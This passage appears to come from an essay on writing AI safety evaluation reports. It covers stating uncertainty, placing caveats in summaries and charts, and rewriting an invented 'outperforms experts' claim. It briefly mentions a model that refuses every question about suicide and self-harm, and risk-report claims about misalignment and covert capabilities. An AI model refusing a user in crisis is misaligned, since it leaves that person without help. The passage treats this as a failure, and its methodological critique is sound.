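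Academic researchers often leave out uncertainty too. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that 21 of 28 sets of results had no measure of variability. Only one of the 28 had confidence intervals for every result. The studies came from an earlier survey of algorithmic hiring, so the count is weak evidence about current system cards.

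Their reanalysis of one hiring study shows that a caveat about how discrimination is defined can matter more than a correct interval. A language model ranked equally qualified job applicants, and the researchers compared how often it selected white men and Black men. Under a common rule, a selection is discriminatory if one group's rate is less than 80% of the other's. By that rule, the model discriminated in 55.4% of cases (95% interval 54.1% to 56.7%). When the researchers instead used a threshold of about 67%, based on statistical significance, the figure fell to 20.7% (interval 19.7% to 21.8%).

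Each interval is two or three points wide, but they are more than 30 points apart. An employer who reads "55%" therefore needs to see the threshold in the same sentence. The interval could go in a table without changing the employer's decision.

Recent documents from and about Anthropic differ considerably in where they place qualifications. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) summarizes its findings on page 9 but gives the limitations of its assessment of misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) on page 67. Readers who stop after the summary will miss those limitations unless the summary repeats them. Some section headings include the qualification, such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anyone who copies that heading also copies the hedge, but not a definition of "very unlikely".

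In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state the review's limitations before its findings. They say that they relied solely on Anthropic's report and that their review was relatively lightweight. They add that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

Critics still complain that developers don't say what results would prove their claims wrong. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, thezvi agrees that the model had not crossed the company's second biology threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. In one exercise, teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Without a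 stated limit, readers cannot tell whether 15 days is far below the threshold or just short of it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the broader criticism that companies rarely explain why their results indicate safety, even though the models' scores often look strong.

### Sentences that people copy

The parts of a report that people are most likely to share without the surrounding text are the headline, the summary sentence, a chart with its title, a comparison with human experts and the decision about a safety threshold. Each is short and contains a conclusion, which makes it easy to repeat.

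Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The longer wording is less impressive, but it prompts readers to ask which tests were used and who built them.

Depending on the metric, calling a model "safer" can be misleading. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals, but Anthropic considers turning away a user in crisis a failure. A developer with only that test could accurately write that the new model "refuses more often" and let readers judge whether that is an improvement. Ryan writes that Anthropic also wants developers to report uncertainty, so that readers can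 tell a real improvement from noise.

Comparisons with people cause similar problems. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier criticism of model reports that claimed scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. A model can score above the average student but far below the average specialist.

The first sentence of a news story can leave out a qualification that appears later. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Further down, the story gives METR's narrower estimate that the models' ability to do "well specified tasks" is improving about twice as fast. It also mentions that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates, and that METR's own team had some disagreements.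 The disagreements would have needed a separate sentence, but the opening could have included "at well-specified tasks".

thezvi cites a METR estimate that AI research inside Anthropic is going about 1.9 times as fast, and potentially up to three times. Faster research and faster improvement on certain tasks are different things. A reader who meets "about twice" in both places could easily take them for the same finding.

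Charts are hard to correct once people have copied them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company replaced a chart of scores on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier puzzle benchmark from ARC Prize, because the original showed results on the public test set. Anthropic also corrected its statement that it had trained only on the benchmark's public training set, because the training data had included the public test set as well. Old copies of the chart include neither correction. A chart title that names the test set and the date would at least help readers notice that a copy is out of date.

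### Rewriting "outperforms experts"

The developer in the invented troubleshooting test wrote that its model "outperforms experts at troubleshooting", because the model answered 94 of 120 questions correctly and the experts averaged 75%. The cheapest repair is to name what the model did. If the questions were multiple choice, the developer could write:

*The model answered 78% of 120 multiple-choice questions about failed experiments correctly. Experts averaged 75%.*

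This version is much harder to misread, even without a caveat. The answer format can change the result, as it did on the virology test, and the developer can state the format in one hyphenated word.

Placing 78% beside 75% still invites readers to conclude that the model is better. But 75% lies inside the model's interval of 70% to 85%, and the experts' average has an error of its own. Suppose that 12 experts took the test and that their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. A different 12 would have had a somewhat different average, and the standard error from this source is 10 / √12 = 2.9 points. Suppose also that comparing the model with the experts question by question gives a standard error of 3.6 points for the choice of questions. Then

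standard error of the lead = √(2.9² + 3.6²) = 4.6 points

The 95% interval for the model's 3.3-point lead runs from about −6 to +12. More questions alone would not settle the comparison, because the error from having only 12 experts would leave an interval of about −2 to +9 even with unlimited questions.

Replacing "outperforms" with "matches" would also be wrong, because the interval allows a lead of 12 points. The developer could write instead:

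*The model answered 78% of 120 multiple-choice questions about failed experiments correctly, too close to the experts' 75% to tell which is better.*

The developer tested the model without human users, so the summary sentence also has to tell readers who worry about misuse that nobody tested novices using it in a laboratory.

The warning about possible contamination doesn't need to be beside the claim. The new sentence no longer claims a lead, so readers would reach the same conclusion with or without the warning. If the developer had kept "outperforms", the warning would have had to be right next to it, because a leak could eliminate the lead. If 16 of the 120 questions leaked and the model answered all of those correctly, it got 78 of the other 104 right, which is exactly 75%.

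A much larger leak would still matter. With 48 leaked questions, the model would have answered only 46 of the other 72 correctly, or 64%. The developer should therefore search its training data and report the result soon after the summary.

Changing the harness or its settings could instead raise the score. The six refusals lowered it by at most five points, but the last doubling of the token limit had raised it by five, so someone deciding on safeguards should not take 78% as the most the model can do.

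For each qualification, the developer can ask what a reader would decide without it. Here the reader is a safety team that has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards:

| Qualification | Likely mistake without it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead too small to interpret | Treating the model as better than experts | Summary sentence |
| Written questions, no novices in a laboratory | Treating the score as a measure of help to novices | Summary sentence |
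| Score still rising with more tokens | Treating 78% as a ceiling | Next sentences |
| Search for leaked questions | Trusting a score that a large leak could explain | Next sentences |
| Interval for the lead | Little, because the summary gives its meaning | Next sentences |
| Six refusals | Little, because they cost at most five points | Table |
| Model version, prompt and harness | None, but other testers need them | Table |

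The summary then reads:

*In our own test, the model answered 78% of 120 multiple-choice questions about failed experiments correctly, too close to the experts' 75% to tell which is better; we did not test whether it helps novices in a laboratory.*

These sentences follow directly:

*The 95% interval for the model's lead is −6 to +12 points, allowing for the choice of questions and of experts. Our last increase in the token limit raised the score by five points, so people with larger budgets may get better answers. We searched our training data and found no copies of the questions, but we cannot rule out reworded ones.*

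The words "in our own test" disclose that the developer was marking its own model, which is one of the conflicts of interest that ISED wants evaluators to declare. Everything else can go in a table:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model's score | 94 of 120; 95% interval 70% to 85% on similar questions, sampling error only |
| Experts | 12 people; average 75%, standard deviation 10 points |
| Answer format | One answer from a list, for the model and the experts |
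| Setup | Exact model version and prompt; basic question-and-answer harness, no tools, 20,000 tokens, one attempt |
| Refusals | Six, marked wrong; score between 78.3% and 83.3% without them |
| Effect of leaks | If 12 questions leaked, 76% on the rest; if 16 leaked, 75% |
| Not tried | Fine-tuning, web search, repeated attempts, photographs |

If publishing a detail would help people misuse the model, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing the detail to an independent body and printing that body's statement in the report.

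Another reader would rank the same caveats differently. A company that wants the model to advise its own trained technicians can supply complete descriptions of failed experiments, so the lack of novices in the evaluation matters less. It would care more about whether the model gives the same answer on every attempt, which a single run cannot show. In interviews by Reuel and colleagues, people who use evaluations said that the lack of some information hindered their work, while other missing information would merely be useful to have, and their priorities depended on their role. A developer that can't write a separate summary for every reader should state which decision the summary is for.

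### The headline, the chart and the threshold

The other sentences that travel alone need the same treatment:

| Part of the report | Version that can stand alone |
|---|---|
| Headline | Model scores close to experts on written laboratory questions |
| Chart title | Accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions, one attempt each, with 95% intervals for similar questions |
| Comparison with experts | The model scored three points above the average of 12 experts, a difference that chance could explain |
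| Threshold decision | We are adding safeguards because this score does not rule out expert-level answers; 80 or fewer correct would have |

The threshold sentence includes the kind of condition that Reed and colleagues could not find in any of the three system cards. Suppose the developer will treat the model as below expert level only if the whole Wilson interval lies below 75%. On 120 questions, that requires 80 or fewer correct answers. For simplicity, this rule takes the experts' 75% as exact, and allowing for its error would lower the limit further.

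The limit means little unless the developer sets it before the test, because a developer that had already seen a score of 85 could move the limit to 85. STREAM therefore also covers whether developers registered their conditions in advance.

Stating the condition also shows its weakness. A model that got 80 questions right with a 20,000-token limit might do better with a higher one, so the developer should add a requirement about the setup, for example that the last doubling of the limit raised the score by less than one point. Even then, the result would cover only written questions, so it would probably not meet Barnett and Thiergart's standard for a valid proxy.

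### Too many caveats

Readers can stop reading caveats when there are too many. About 20 of STREAM's criteria apply to a typical benchmark, so a developer with ten benchmarks would have to give roughly 200 answers. Putting them all in the summary would make the two or three that matter hard to find. Reuel and colleagues note that manual checklists take a lot of work to fill in and that this kind of documentation has not been widely adopted.

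Ranking by decision deals with much of this, because most of the 200 answers belong in tables for people who want to check or repeat the tests. The rewriting also removed some caveats instead of moving them. If the developer writes "multiple-choice questions about failed experiments", it doesn't need a separate warning that the test may not capture all aspects of troubleshooting. The developer can also cut general remarks such as "benchmarks have limitations".

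Sometimes a caveat cancels the claim beside it. Readers of "The model outperforms experts, although the difference may be due to chance" have to accept a conclusion and then give it up. The developer should withdraw the claim, which makes the text shorter and more accurate.

Developers decide which caveats to move to a table, and they may be tempted to move the embarrassing ones. To check their choice before publication, they could give the summary to ten people outside the project, ask what they would decide, then show them the full table and ask again. If several change their minds, something in the table belongs in the summary. Even if nobody does, up to about a quarter of similar readers might, so a check this small can reveal only obvious mistakes. The experiments on caveats in news stories used short texts with at most one caveat each, so they don't show how many a summary can hold,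 and the limit of two is a judgement.

### Caveats as cover

A developer can also use caveats to avoid ever being wrong. "Results may overstate or understate real-world risk" fits any outcome. Caveats that sound more specific can have the same effect. One heading in Anthropic's August report claims that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and another, under limitations, warns that they "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". On their own, the two headings fit almost any later discovery. Readers can hold the company to the claim only if it also explains what evidence would count against it.

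A useful caveat makes a claim that evidence could disprove. For example, an uplift trial could disprove "We expect 78% to be higher than the share of failed experiments that the model would help a novice rescue" by showing that the share is 85%. "At least 20 points higher" would be a stronger claim. The developer could also turn the caveat about tokens into a prediction, such as that the next doubling of the limit will add less than five points. Another team with access to the model and the questions could easily check this. STREAM already has a criterion for predictions about near-term performance.

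Outside evaluators may soon have more opportunity to check such statements, because AI companies have promised to give them access like that of employees. In response, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators try to verify or falsify the developers' own safety claims and publish what they find. They could test the claim that fewer than 81 correct answers rules out expert-level performance, or that the score has stopped rising with more tokens, but they could not test a caveat as vague as "results may understate capability".
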